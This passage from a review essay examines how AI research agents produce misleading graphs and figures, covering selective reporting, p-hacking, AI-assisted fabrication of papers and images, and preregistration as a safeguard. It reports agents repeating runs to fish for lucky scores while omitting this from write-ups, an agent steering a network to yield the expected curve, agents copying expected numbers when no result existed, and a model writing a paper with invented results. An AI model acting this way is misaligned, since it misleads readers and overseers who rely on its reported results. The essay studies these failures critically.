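Neither the hand-labelled sample nor the checker covers values that appear only in graphs. The checker reads the paper's source text, in which a graph is a reference to an image file. In the worked example, it could check a sentence that gives an accuracy of 0.86 with 1,600 examples, but not accuracies that appear only as points in the image. The four-in-five figure therefore applies to text and tables. Graphs could be better or worse, because a plotting script that reads a whole column of results avoids retyping errors but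 misplaces every point if it reads the wrong column.

Certification also checks only that the number in a sentence matches the result file. If an agent replaces a measurement with a formula and saves the output under a valid label, the checker would accept it, because it can't detect whether the values in the result file came from the experiment.

### Submitting the best of many runs

A number can come from the source a paper gives and still mislead, if the agent picked it from many others without saying so. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a case from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked them to invent a better way to refine a language model after its initial training. They compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had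 seen.

Both agents struggled to make progress and started repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary from run to run by chance, so the best of many runs looks like an improvement even when the method has no effect. If scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 75 per cent and a standard deviation of two points, the best of three runs averages 76.7 per cent and the best of ten averages 78.1. An agent that picks the best run separately for each dataset gets a similar boost on every one.

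The transcripts show both models recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

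Excluding the gains from repeated runs left little improvement. Fable 5's method brought none, and Sol's achieved 35 per cent of the published technique's gains on a generous reading, or 15 per cent after an adjustment for its slower training. One research task and two submissions are too little evidence to estimate a rate. But the checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built would not have flagged the inflated scores, because they came from real runs and were presumably labelled correctly.

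Reporting the best run is acceptable when the reader knows about it. *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark for innovation by AI agents, reports the best score from three runs and says so alongside its results. For a graph, a few words in the caption would be enough to tell the reader.

Agents don't always exploit chance in this way. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave agents a training recipe to improve and an estimate of how much results varied at random. In 62 of about 100 attempts, the agent measured the variation itself instead of trusting the estimate, and these attempts were concentrated at the top of the results table. An agent can repeat a run to measure the noise or to get a lucky score, and a reader can't tell which it did without the full list of runs.

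### Thirty comparisons in pure noise

An agent can also select results within a single dataset, by comparing many variables and reporting the pair that stands out. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski tested this with a dataset of 100 simulated people, each with five demographic characteristics and six measures of behaviour. All the values were random noise. He gave the dataset to Claude Code and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns.

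Claude reported that people with more education took part in fewer leisure activities, and graphed the decline. The p-value was 0.019, below the 0.05 threshold that researchers commonly use to call a result significant. A p-value is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if the variables are unrelated.

Five characteristics and six behaviours give 5 × 6 = 30 pairings. In pure noise, each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing significant, so the expected number of false findings is 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is

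1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

An agent that searches all thirty pairings will therefore find a seemingly significant result in about four out of five datasets that contain no real relationship. It will find a p-value of 0.019 or lower in 44 per cent of such datasets.

When Kucharski asked whether the analysis was robust, Claude withdrew the finding. It applied the standard Bonferroni correction, multiplying the p-value by the number of tests it had run, roughly 25, and got 0.475, which is far from significant. Claude was evidently able to apply the correction but had not done so unprompted.

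In a fresh session with the same data, Claude reported different patterns just as confidently. The main finding was that women reported twice as many leisure activities as men, with a p-value of 0.0001, and Claude offered an explanation for the gap. Running thirty comparisons doesn't account for this result, because noise would produce a p-value that low in only about 0.3 per cent of such datasets. The dataset may have been an unusual draw, or Claude may have used a test that didn't suit the data. Either way, the finding would have survived a correction for thirty tests, so a reader can't rely on that correction alone.

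Every average plotted in these graphs can correctly summarize the file that Claude received, with no number invented or misplaced. Each graph is still faulty because it shows one comparison and leaves out the others, and a reader needs to know how many there were to judge the one shown.

Expert reviewers sometimes suspect this kind of selection even though they can't count the discarded attempts. In another test, agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, and the original authors reviewed the results. R&D World quotes one reviewer, David Africa, who wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". Both papers were rejected.

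The judge in the *Into the Unknown* benchmark recorded selective reporting in only 5 per cent of the relevant verdicts. Selective reporting may have been rare there, or the judge may have had trouble finding it, since an agent can delete an unfavourable run or never log it.

### Whether four in five holds elsewhere

The researchers' own test with altered numbers weakens the four-in-five figure. In that test, 88 per cent of values that were certainly wrong matched something in the files, so most invented values would match something too. If the agents had made up all 53 unsupported numbers, about 47 would have matched by chance, which is how many matches the annotators found.

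The agents did not necessarily invent the unsupported numbers. Some matches are too specific to dismiss as coincidence, such as a fidelity of 0.9992 that belongs to another run of the same experiment. Others look like coincidences. One agent's figure of 1.57 matches a timing line, but the agent more likely computed the value without saving it or made it up. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say there are a few such unrelated matches but don't give a count for each pattern. If ten of the 47 matches were coincidences, the uncorrected share of misplaced numbers would fall from 89 to 70 per cent. Misplaced numbers would probably still be the majority, but four in five is better read as the share of unsupported numbers that have a match in the files than as the share that agents copied from the wrong place.

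The conditions of the benchmark also discouraged invention. Lee and colleagues supplied the data, working code and the computing power that the scientists thought necessary, and told the agents in advance that every number had to be traceable to a log. Agents in other tests invented results when software would not install, an experiment crashed or a reviewer asked for an experiment they could not run. An agent with fewer resources and less explicit rules might well invent more. Alfaqeeh and colleagues limit their finding to this benchmark.

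### Whether the kind of error matters to a reader

A false curve misleads a reader who only wants to know if accuracy rises with more data, whether it comes from an invented value or a misread column. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined two public rankings of AI agents and reported misleading scores that nobody had invented. On one ranking, a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on airline customer-service tasks, but it often ended its conversations in a way that never triggered the grading program, and the ranking stored those ungraded attempts as failures. The gap was therefore poor evidence that specialisation helps. In another case, a check misread four files and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without an error message.

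Whether a wrong number is misplaced or invented affects how it can be corrected. Liu graded the missing conversations from the published files, which closed the gap without any new runs. If the scores had been invented, there would have been no conversations to grade, and the agents would have had to do the tasks again.

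## The view that the main danger is people who want false figures

According to the third view, people who want false figures are a greater danger than careless research agents. An honest user would want to fix invented or misplaced values, but someone with a product to sell or a publication quota to meet can ask an AI system for a graph that supports a chosen conclusion, and for a paper to go with it.

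Suppose that, in the worked example, a company that sells training data wants to show that classifiers improve with more data. The figure specification then describes the curve the company has decided to publish, regardless of the results. Clearly labelled result files would not prevent this, because the company also controls those files.

The main argument for this view is that language models reduce the time and knowledge of the field needed to invent convincing data. In Semafor's *AI is prepared to commit science fraud research finds*, an economist says that one romance author used ChatGPT to go from publishing 10 novels a year to 200, and that fraudulent scientists could increase their output in the same way.

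### How readily language models help

In January 2026 Alexander Alemi and Paul Ginsparg published a test of how far 13 language models comply with requests for fraudulent or worthless papers. Alemi works at Anthropic but took part in a personal capacity. Ginsparg, a physicist at Cornell University, founded arXiv, the online repository where many scientists post papers before peer review. According to Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*, they wanted to know how easily a language model would produce papers to submit to arXiv, which has had a surge in submissions.

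Claude Code did most of the work of designing and running the test, which used five classes of request ranked by how malicious they were. The mildest came from a curious amateur with a theory about gravity, and the worst asked for help with fraud, such as putting a competitor's name on bad papers to damage their reputation. A language model then judged how much each answer helped the user.

GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked only once, but in longer conversations every model eventually helped with at least some. Anthropic's Claude models resisted most, while xAI's Grok models and early versions of GPT resisted least. In one case, Grok-4 was asked for a machine-learning paper with invented results and wrote one, including the false numbers. It described the paper as "completely fictional", but a graph of those numbers would look like a graph of real results.

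The finding that every model helped is weaker than it sounds, because some requests were naive rather than dishonest, and an answer could count as help just for containing information the user might act on. Anthropic used a stricter measure in its own tests, counting only content that someone could use fraudulently. Claude Opus 4.6 produced such content about 1 per cent of the time, and Grok-3 more than 30 per cent.

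Both tests have a conflict of interest. An Anthropic employee helped to start the first, an Anthropic product largely designed it, and Anthropic's models ranked highest. The ranking may still be right, but the variation among models matters more, since a person who wants a false paper needs only one model that will write it.

Refusals also depend on whether a request looks dishonest. Smoothing a curve and generating synthetic data are ordinary research tasks, and the model has no way to check how the user will use the output. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, an article on materials science, describes its author's own trials with models such as Google's Gemini. Within minutes, and without objecting on ethical grounds, the models could write reusable code for manipulating X-ray-type diffraction data or smoothing the curves from long battery tests.

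### Papers with no experiments behind them

A false paper does harm only if someone believes it. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI reviewers would believe one. They adapted the AI Scientist's design and removed the experiments, so that a language model made up the results, wrote the plotting code and drafted the paper from a topic alone. They planned to generate 600 papers, four on each of 25 topics in each of six setups. Five setups each used one kind of misleading presentation, which they call TooGoodGains, BaselineSelect, StatTheater, CoherencePolish and ProofGap. The sixth combined all five.

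Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed each paper without access to code or data. Jiang and colleagues averaged the three scores and used 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, to set two thresholds for acceptance. The stricter threshold, a score of 7, was meant to match the conference's acceptance rate of 31.7 per cent. The looser one, 6.67, was the score above which a paper had at least an even chance of acceptance by the human reviewers.

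In the preprint, the reviewers accepted 32 to 67 per cent of the fabricated papers at the stricter threshold and 49 to 82 per cent at the looser one, depending on the setup. At least one reviewer did raise a concern about integrity in 31 to 52 per cent of the papers, again depending on the setup.

But those concerns often had little effect on the score. The o3 model still gave accepting scores to between 26 and 52 per cent of the papers it flagged. The other two models were sometimes even more inconsistent, but they flagged fewer than ten papers in each setup, too few for a reliable percentage. An editor who sorted submissions by score could therefore miss a warning in a reviewer's comments.

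Asking the reviewers to look for fabrication did not solve this. Jiang and colleagues tried it on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share with at least one warning rose from 57 to 86 per cent, but the share accepted at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28 to 44 per cent. The best detector, o3, flagged 82 per cent of the fabricated papers and 45 per cent of the real ones. The other two did no better than guessing. All three are 2025 models, so these rates are weak evidence of how current models would do.

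### Two acceptance rates for the same study

The abstract of the *BadScientist* preprint gives an acceptance rate of up to 82.0 per cent. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) published the paper in July 2026 at ACL, a major conference on language processing, and the abstract of that version gives "up to 18%". The two abstracts are otherwise almost the same, and the published one does not explain the change.

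The published figure is therefore 18 per cent, but it doesn't fit the preprint's detailed results, in which no setup has an acceptance rate below 32 per cent. The two headline figures, 18 and 82 per cent, add up to 100, so somebody may have confused the share of papers accepted with the share rejected. New experiments or a different threshold could also have lowered the rate.

On the preprint's figures, fabricated papers do at least as well as real submissions to the conference, but at 18 per cent they would do clearly worse, and reviewers would reject most of them. Until Jiang and colleagues explain the change, neither number is a reliable estimate of how often fabricated papers are accepted. Both abstracts still report that reviewers gave accepting scores despite their concerns, and that detection was barely better than chance.

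The study's records don't settle the matter either. According to its project page, *BadScientist* (2025) won a best paper award at Agents4Science, the conference for AI-authored work whose submissions Chen and colleagues later audited. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), which Claude Code wrote, found that the submission linked to an outside repository but contained no result files and no code for calculating the acceptance rates. The audit wrongly treats Claude Code's unfamiliarity with GPT-5, o3 and the other models as evidence that they don't exist. But the result files are still missing, so the 82 per cent can't be traced to its source within the submission.

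### Generated images in place of measurements

In biology, an image is often the measurement. A western blot, for example, shows proteins as bands, and a darker band means more protein. Changing the bands can reverse the result of an experiment.

Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, tested whether experts could spot images altered to change an experiment's result. They took 52 real images from 16 published studies, some of western blots and some of tumours grown under the skin of laboratory animals. They used OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 to make an altered version of each that appeared to show a different result. They showed the images to 24 researchers who were active peer reviewers, all with PhDs and more than five years' experience.

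The researchers were right 50.5 per cent of the time on average, which is what guessing would achieve. They called 38.5 per cent of the altered images fake, and the same share of the real ones. Luo and colleagues deliberately used researchers with no forensic training, because ordinary peer reviewers have none.

Of three commercial detectors, two did somewhat better than guessing and one did no better. They scored 0.79, 0.73 and 0.49 on the usual measure, the area under the curve, which is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random real image. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

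A score of 0.79 is less useful than it looks, because most submitted images are presumably real. A detector of about that quality might catch 70 per cent of fakes and wrongly flag 30 per cent of real images. If 20 of 1,000 images were fake, it would flag 14 fakes and 294 real images, so only about one flag in 22 would be correct. An editor could use it to choose which authors to ask for original images, but not to accuse anyone.

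The study covers only two kinds of image, and Luo and colleagues discarded failed forgeries, so the results don't show how often an attempt at forgery succeeds. Detectors also vary widely. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* (2025) tested three free tools on 48 generated blots, and the tools caught 96, 71 and 19 per cent of them.

How well experts detect other kinds of generated image varies between studies. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* cites a survey in which 250 scientists saw real and generated microscope images, and the experts were right only 40 to 51 per cent of the time. Radiologists did better in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, recognising 45 per cent of the generated chest X-rays and wrongly suspecting only 7.6 per cent of the real ones. But they knew they were looking for fakes, and peer reviewers usually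 have no such warning. In another study, which ReachMD summarises, only seven of 17 radiologists noticed that a set of X-rays included generated ones when nobody had told them.

Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026) reports that research fraud investigators are adopting newer image detectors, though experts warn that these struggle to keep up. Such tools would be unsuited to most graphs, because ordinary plotting software draws invented values just as it draws real ones, leaving no unnatural texture or lighting to detect.

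### A false clinical dataset from 2023

Numbers can sometimes be checked for signs of invention, as an early case showed. In 2023 the eye specialists Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that they had used GPT-4 to create a false clinical dataset. They wanted to see whether it would support a conclusion chosen in advance, that one type of corneal transplant gives better results than another. It produced records for hundreds of patients who did not exist, in which the preferred operation had better results, although a real trial had found similar outcomes for the two.

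*Nature* asked two biostatisticians, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, to examine the data. They found that many patients' names did not fit their recorded sex. Measurements of patients' eyes before and after surgery were uncorrelated, although one would expect some correlation in real patients. Too many of the patients' ages ended in 7 or 8.

These checks all needed the individual records. A graph of average eyesight after each operation would have shown two believable values without any of the clues. The case is also three years old, and the faults in GPT-4's data are a poor guide to what a current model would produce.

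### Whether AI has made fraud more common

Sceptics of the third view reply that scientific fraud is much older than language models. The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön published fabricated graphs in leading journals around 2000. Paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers to researchers who need publications, were also well established before ChatGPT. *In the early 2000s about one in a hundred published cancer research* (Lagidze, 2026) reports that about 1 per cent of cancer papers showed signs of coming from a paper mill in the early 2000s, and nearly one in six by 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so it can't explain that rise.

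This history suggests that the difficulty of making false figures was not the main thing holding fraud back, and that pressure to publish and weak checking matter at least as much. It doesn't show that AI is harmless. Paper mills already have customers and know how to get papers into journals, so a cheaper way of producing papers would help them at once.

The extent of fraud is uncertain. Lacsina, in *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge*, describes a screening tool that looks for signs linked to paper mills. A flagged paper may be genuine, and the tool may miss a careful fake. Confirmed cases are much fewer. According to an editorial that SciELO, a publisher of open-access journals, summarised in 2025, articles known to be intentional bad science make up a very small share of all those published. That count includes only detected cases, so the true figure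 could lie anywhere between the two.

Faults that a database can reveal are easier to count. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reports on invented researchers, with names such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, who recur in AI-generated papers. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked about 2.5 million biomedical papers for another such fault, invented references, and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They found about 4 invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. At the time of the check, 98.4 per cent of the affected papers had no correction or retraction.

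A false graph can't be checked against a database as a reference can, because no database lists the experiments that really took place. Even the count of false references doesn't show how much of the increase is deliberate. Topaz told Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, that the study did not establish a cause, and that paper mills and changes in how journals index and review papers may have contributed. He began the work after an AI tool he was using to polish a commentary inserted a reference to a nonexistent paper. He missed it when he checked the references, and a journal editor caught it.

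## Does choosing the graph before the results cause the mismatch?

A figure specification settles part of a graph before there are results to plot. Scientists often do this on purpose so that nobody can adjust the design to flatter the results. With AI agents, though, the worry is that knowing what the curve should look like may lead them to produce that curve whatever the results are.

Some evidence supports both arguments. Expected results affect what agents report, most clearly when the real result is missing. But no published experiment appears to have compared agents that planned a graph with agents that didn't, so whether planning itself causes mismatches is untested.

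### Why scientists fix the design first

In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". A researcher who does this finds a pattern in the data and then writes the paper as if they had predicted it. The pattern may be due to chance, like the ones Claude found in Kucharski's random numbers, and it can't test the hypothesis it suggested.

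Preregistration guards against this. Before collecting data, the researcher files a dated record of the hypothesis, the measures and the analysis plan. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees in principle to publish the study before anyone knows the results, which removes much of the incentive to find positive ones. In clinical trials, statisticians often prepare table shells, which have a title, row labels and column headings but empty cells. They can do the same for graphs.

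A table shell is much like a figure specification, but it contains no expected values. Planning the graph makes selective reporting harder. In the worked example, comparing the paper with a specification that listed all five training-set sizes would reveal if the points at 400 and 1,600 had been dropped without disclosure.

Research agents can keep to such commitments. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), an agent running a research loop on navigation for four-legged robots recorded in advance what result would count against each hypothesis. One change improved the score by 2.6 points, but the agent had required 3, so it marked the hypothesis as falsified. Two researchers ran different versions of the loop, and the agents rejected 20 of 27 hypotheses in one and 19 of 27 in the other. The paper concludes that the loop's structure is enough to stop agents from chasing high scores,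 but the comparison can't establish that because both versions had this structure.

*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026), on agents that manage computer clusters, also includes a table, written before the runs, that sets out what each outcome will mean. The work continues if two of three results are significant, leads to a limited release if they are mixed, and changes direction if there is no effect. This makes it harder to present an ambiguous result as a success.

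These safeguards are weaker when experiments are quick and easy to run. Nobody can run a five-year clinical trial in private to see how it turns out, but an agent can finish fifteen small runs, look at the results and only then write down its prediction. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) raises this problem for studies that use language models as research instruments, and proposes registering the analysis for a model that has not been released yet. For a research agent, a dated specification is useful only if the execution log shows that no relevant run came before it.

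### How an expected result can shape the graph

Many research agents work towards an expected result. FARS sets its criteria for success before the runs, and another project, ResearchArena, asks for expected outcomes in its planning guidelines. If the specification includes an expected curve, the agent can use it in place of results when a run fails.

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) made 310 tasks from 100 papers by removing one results graph at a time and leaving the caption and the rest of the paper in place. The agent has an hour to repeat the experiment, on a smaller scale if necessary, and draw the missing graph. Before running anything, it can often work out from the caption and the paper's text what the graph should show.

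In one task, the missing graph showed a small neural network that had learned to generate a regular rectangular wave. When training failed, Codex steered the network towards the wave by choosing its starting values and adding training objectives, then picked a saved version that showed the desired result. The plotted values came from a real network, but one that Codex had set up to produce them. Falck and colleagues were training a rival agent, Faraday, and chose their examples from the tasks where it beat the other agents by the widest margins, so this case doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

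Grading can encourage it. One of the graphs showed a language model forgetting old facts as it learned new ones. The grading instructions for that task give full marks for effort if an agent notices that the expected forgetting is absent and adjusts the experiment, for example by raising the learning rate (the size of each training step). This is partly reasonable in a replication, where a missing effect often means a faulty setup. In new research, no published result justifies that assumption, and an agent that keeps adjusting the experiment until the predicted curve appears has selected its result.

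Agents are less likely to comply when the request is blunt. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a supervisor asked agents to change a recorded result from 0.710 to 0.850 because the hypothesis predicted about 0.85. Two agents refused, and one of them, Claude Code, suggested reporting 0.710 and discussing why it differed from the prediction. If expectations distort graphs, they probably do so less openly than in this request.

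### Reading a true graph wrongly

An agent can also draw the right graph and then describe the one it expected. Posit, a company that makes data-analysis software, tests for this with an evaluation called bluffbench. In *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, Couch and Altman (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to plot data and describe the graphs.

Eleven of the samples used famous teaching datasets that Couch and Altman had secretly altered. In a table of cars, they replaced each car's horsepower with the highest horsepower in the table minus that car's own. Fuel efficiency normally falls as horsepower rises, but in the altered data it rose. All three AI models plotted the altered data but still reported that fuel efficiency fell as horsepower rose.

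Another thirteen samples used new data with names that suggested a trend the data didn't have. In one, exam scores were almost unrelated to weekly study time, apart from a sharp jump among students who studied 20 to 25 hours. Claude noticed the jump but still reported that more study went with slightly better scores.

Each model saw every sample three times, giving 33 answers on the altered datasets and 39 on the new ones. A later post by the same authors, *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (2026), gives the original scores as single digits on the altered data and 50 to 65 per cent on the new data. On graphs with neutral names, the models scored 67 to 85 per cent. A chart in the post shows Sonnet 4.5 at 12 per cent on the altered data, not in single digits, but with 33 answers the difference between 9 and 12 per cent is one answer.

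The models could mostly read the graphs accurately. In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* (January 2026), Altman and Couch reported that three models scored 85 to 100 per cent on graphs labelled only with names such as x and y. They also had a second copy of the model describe each graph without seeing the conversation, and told it to ignore the axis labels. Its descriptions were fairly accurate, but the main model usually doubted or ignored them. Asking the model to describe only the visual elements before interpreting the graph raised accuracy to 92 per cent on the new data but did not improve it on the altered datasets.

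Newer models do much better. The table shows each record score on the altered datasets, by the date the model came out.

| Model | Release | Correct on altered familiar data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B | March 2026 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

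Fable 5's score is probably too low, because most of its failures came on samples that triggered a biology safety filter, which passed the question to an older model. But Couch and Altman warn that newer models may have seen bluffbench in their training data.

In July 2026 Posit described a test that comes closer to planning a graph before seeing the results. The researchers told the model to alter the data, which gave it enough information to predict the graph, and then tampered with the graph so that it showed the original relationship. The models reliably detected the mismatch. This suggests that a stated expectation doesn't prevent current models from detecting a graph that contradicts it, at least when the contradiction is stark.

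Models still miss subtler problems. Posit's second version, bluffbench2, hides realistic faults in the data, such as a stuck sensor or a few values filled in along a straight line. Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best score, 16 per cent. Posit attributes the misses to limited vision, because models usually mentioned the faults when the researchers made them more visible. Models sometimes added an unrequested fitted trend line, which seemed to make them much less likely to notice the fault. A specification for a smooth curve should therefore include the individual points too.

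The original bluffbench gave the models no plan, so their expectations came from training and from the names of the variables. A model shown a graph with "accuracy" on one axis and "training examples" on the other will probably expect a rising curve with or without a specification.

### Ignoring evidence outside graphs

Agents also disregard results that arrive as numbers or text. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open model GPT-OSS-120b. In one task, the agent had to identify the substances in a solution by choosing tests and interpreting the results.

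To study the reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step of a run as, for example, forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence or updating a belief. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports 619 labelled runs. In 68 per cent of them, the agent gathered evidence but did not use it. In 53 per cent it stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and in 71 per cent it never updated a belief. The agent changed a belief after a contrary result in only 26 per cent of runs.

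That last figure is a share of all the labelled runs, including any in which the first hypothesis was right and needed no revision, so it doesn't mean that agents resisted contrary evidence three times out of four.

Agents ignored evidence in 82 per cent of runs on tasks with a set procedure and in 60 per cent of runs that called for forming and testing hypotheses. If they did this mainly to protect their hypotheses, the second figure should be higher than the first. General carelessness with results fits better, although the kinds of evidence in the two groups may not be comparable.

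*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) used newer models and changed the evidence directly. When the researchers reversed the data behind an answer, 61 per cent of runs followed the new data and 30 per cent kept the old answer, mostly without mentioning any conflict. When they removed the data, 35 per cent of runs stated that the remaining data couldn't settle the question, but 84 per cent of those gave the original answer anyway. Only about 6 per cent of all runs, then, noted the gap and withheld that answer. The original answers often agreed with established biology, so the agents may have relied on what they already knew, much as the models in bluffbench did.

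One possible response is to make the agent write down and track its expectation. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) had an agent give each hypothesis a starting probability and record every later change in a log that it could only add to. Only evidence that passed a validation check could change the probability. The agent could call a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below.

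Across three materials-science tasks, the agent revised some hypotheses from probable to improbable after seeing the evidence, and others from improbable to probable. But every hypothesis to which it initially gave a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have been confident only when it had good reason, or may have tested the hypotheses it favoured too leniently. The second possibility matters for graphs planned before the results, because an agent would probably be very confident that accuracy rises with more data.

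### Experiments that come close to testing the cause

To show that planning a graph causes mismatches, an experiment would have to keep the agent, task and data the same and change only the plan. Several studies from 2026 have varied an agent's expectations in other ways.

The closest paper is *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, by Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026). They gave Claude Code and Codex the data and code from 54 published papers and set them 221 tasks, most of which involved reproducing a result. Ten of the tasks lacked necessary data or code, so the correct answer was that the result couldn't be reproduced. Both agents got all ten right in each of three attempts.

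The researchers then repeated the test with the published paper included, so the agents could see the expected results. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 93.4 to 94.5 per cent for Claude Code and from 62.1 to 65.4 per cent for Codex. On the impossible tasks, where both had scored 100 per cent, accuracy fell to 63.3 per cent for Claude Code (11 wrong answers out of 30) and 90 per cent for Codex (3 out of 30). The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't compute it.

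Ten tasks are a small sample, and three attempts at the same task aren't independent. Still, the agents and the tasks were the same in both conditions, so seeing the expected results is the likely cause of the errors. The harm also came in the tasks with no real result to report, as would be expected if agents invent results.

In a third version, Alizadeh and colleagues gave Codex and Claude Code the paper and told them to look for defensible analyses that came closest to the published findings. Codex's accuracy on the impossible tasks fell further, to 60 per cent. Claude Code scored 70 per cent, slightly better than with the paper alone.

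Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, varied the agent's belief. For each of four research questions, such as whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, they gave 20 agents one opinion and 20 the opposing one. All 40 received the same data and an instruction to analyse it rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

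In the first round, the two groups got almost identical results. The results diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when the agents chose which model to report. On immigration, the final gap was 72 per cent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. Shuffling the data so that immigration had no relationship with attitudes to welfare reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

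The groups also differed when the researchers specified in advance which quantity to estimate. Naming the vertical axis doesn't prevent this, because the agent can still choose which observations to include and which variables to adjust for. These results support fixing more of the analysis in advance, as preregistration does. The comparison is between agents with opposing beliefs, so it doesn't show how an agent with no stated belief would behave.

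Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a language model summaries of statistical results and varied the wording of the request, including a neutral version. With neutral wording, only one of 120 responses misjudged the findings. When asked to look only for weaknesses, the model cast unwarranted doubt on a genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses.

When the request was for the strongest positive case, all 30 responses about a small, inconclusive study were wrong, but most of them stated too confidently that there was no effect, the opposite of what was requested. So the wording of a request can change the reported finding without moving it towards the desired answer. When a summary contained a confounded result, one for which the statistics made another explanation clear, none of the wordings led to a factual error.

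Falck and colleagues may have collected some of the missing evidence. They had a language model rewrite ten of their papers to make a different claim, usually the reverse of the original. One rewritten paper stated that a correction step in a standard training method was unnecessary, although the original had found that it mattered. An agent that ran the experiment faithfully might get a graph that contradicted its caption. But they report only overall scores, so readers can't tell how many graphs matched the caption and how many matched the data.

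A direct test would be fairly easy. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that researchers can run the same agent repeatedly on altered data. In the worked example, one group of agents would get no specification, another the axes only, a third the axes and a rising curve, and a fourth the axes and a falling curve. Researchers would have to make some runs crash. If the false graphs rose in the third group and fell in the fourth, the specified curve would be the cause. If they rose about equally often in all four groups, the agents' own expectations would be the better explanation.

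### What an agent may settle in advance

An agent can plan a graph's design before it has results, as the case for preregistration supports, without deciding in advance what the graph will show. The evidence of harm is about expecting a particular result.

| Part of the graph | When to settle it | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Axes and units | Before the runs | Accuracy against number of training examples |
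| Range | Before the runs, with room for any result | Accuracy from 0 to 1 |
| Series and number of runs | Before the runs | Five sizes, three seeds each |
| Statistical test | Before the runs | Difference between 100 and 1,600 examples |
| Prediction | Before the runs, in a separate file | A rise of 0.14 |
| Plotted values | After the runs, from the result file | 0.72, 0.76, 0.73, 0.77, 0.75 |
| Finding in the caption | After the graph | No clear trend |

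The prediction is worth keeping because nobody can tell without it whether the experiment confirmed what the agent expected. But the plotting script doesn't need it, and neither does whoever writes the first draft of the caption.

In practice, this takes four steps.

1. The agent saves a dated specification before the first run, in a place where it can't change it later.
2. The plotting script reads every value from the result file. If a run failed, its point stays blank.
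3. The agent writes the caption last, with the graph and the stored numbers in front of it. A separate model that has not seen the prediction could write the first draft. Posit's experiments give this some support, although the second model there also had instructions to ignore the axis labels.
4. The paper lists every departure from the specification, such as a missing seed or a different range, and gives the reason.

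In the worked example, the difference in accuracy between training on 100 and 1,600 examples is 2 correct answers out of 75, or about 0.03. If the answers are independent, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) runs from −0.11 to 0.17. An honest caption could read: "Mean accuracy over three seeds at five training-set sizes. The data show no clear trend, but are too few to rule out the predicted rise of 0.14."

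Falck and colleagues print a checklist that covers much of the same ground. It tells the agent to:

- label the axes with the quantities it actually ran, so that a small model doesn't carry the size of the model in the original paper;
- plot the full range, including the parts where the result is unfavourable;
- draw the graph directly from the results file;
- read every number in the write-up, such as the count of seeds, from the final files;
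- describe the method as the code carried it out, and disclose choices it made after seeing results.

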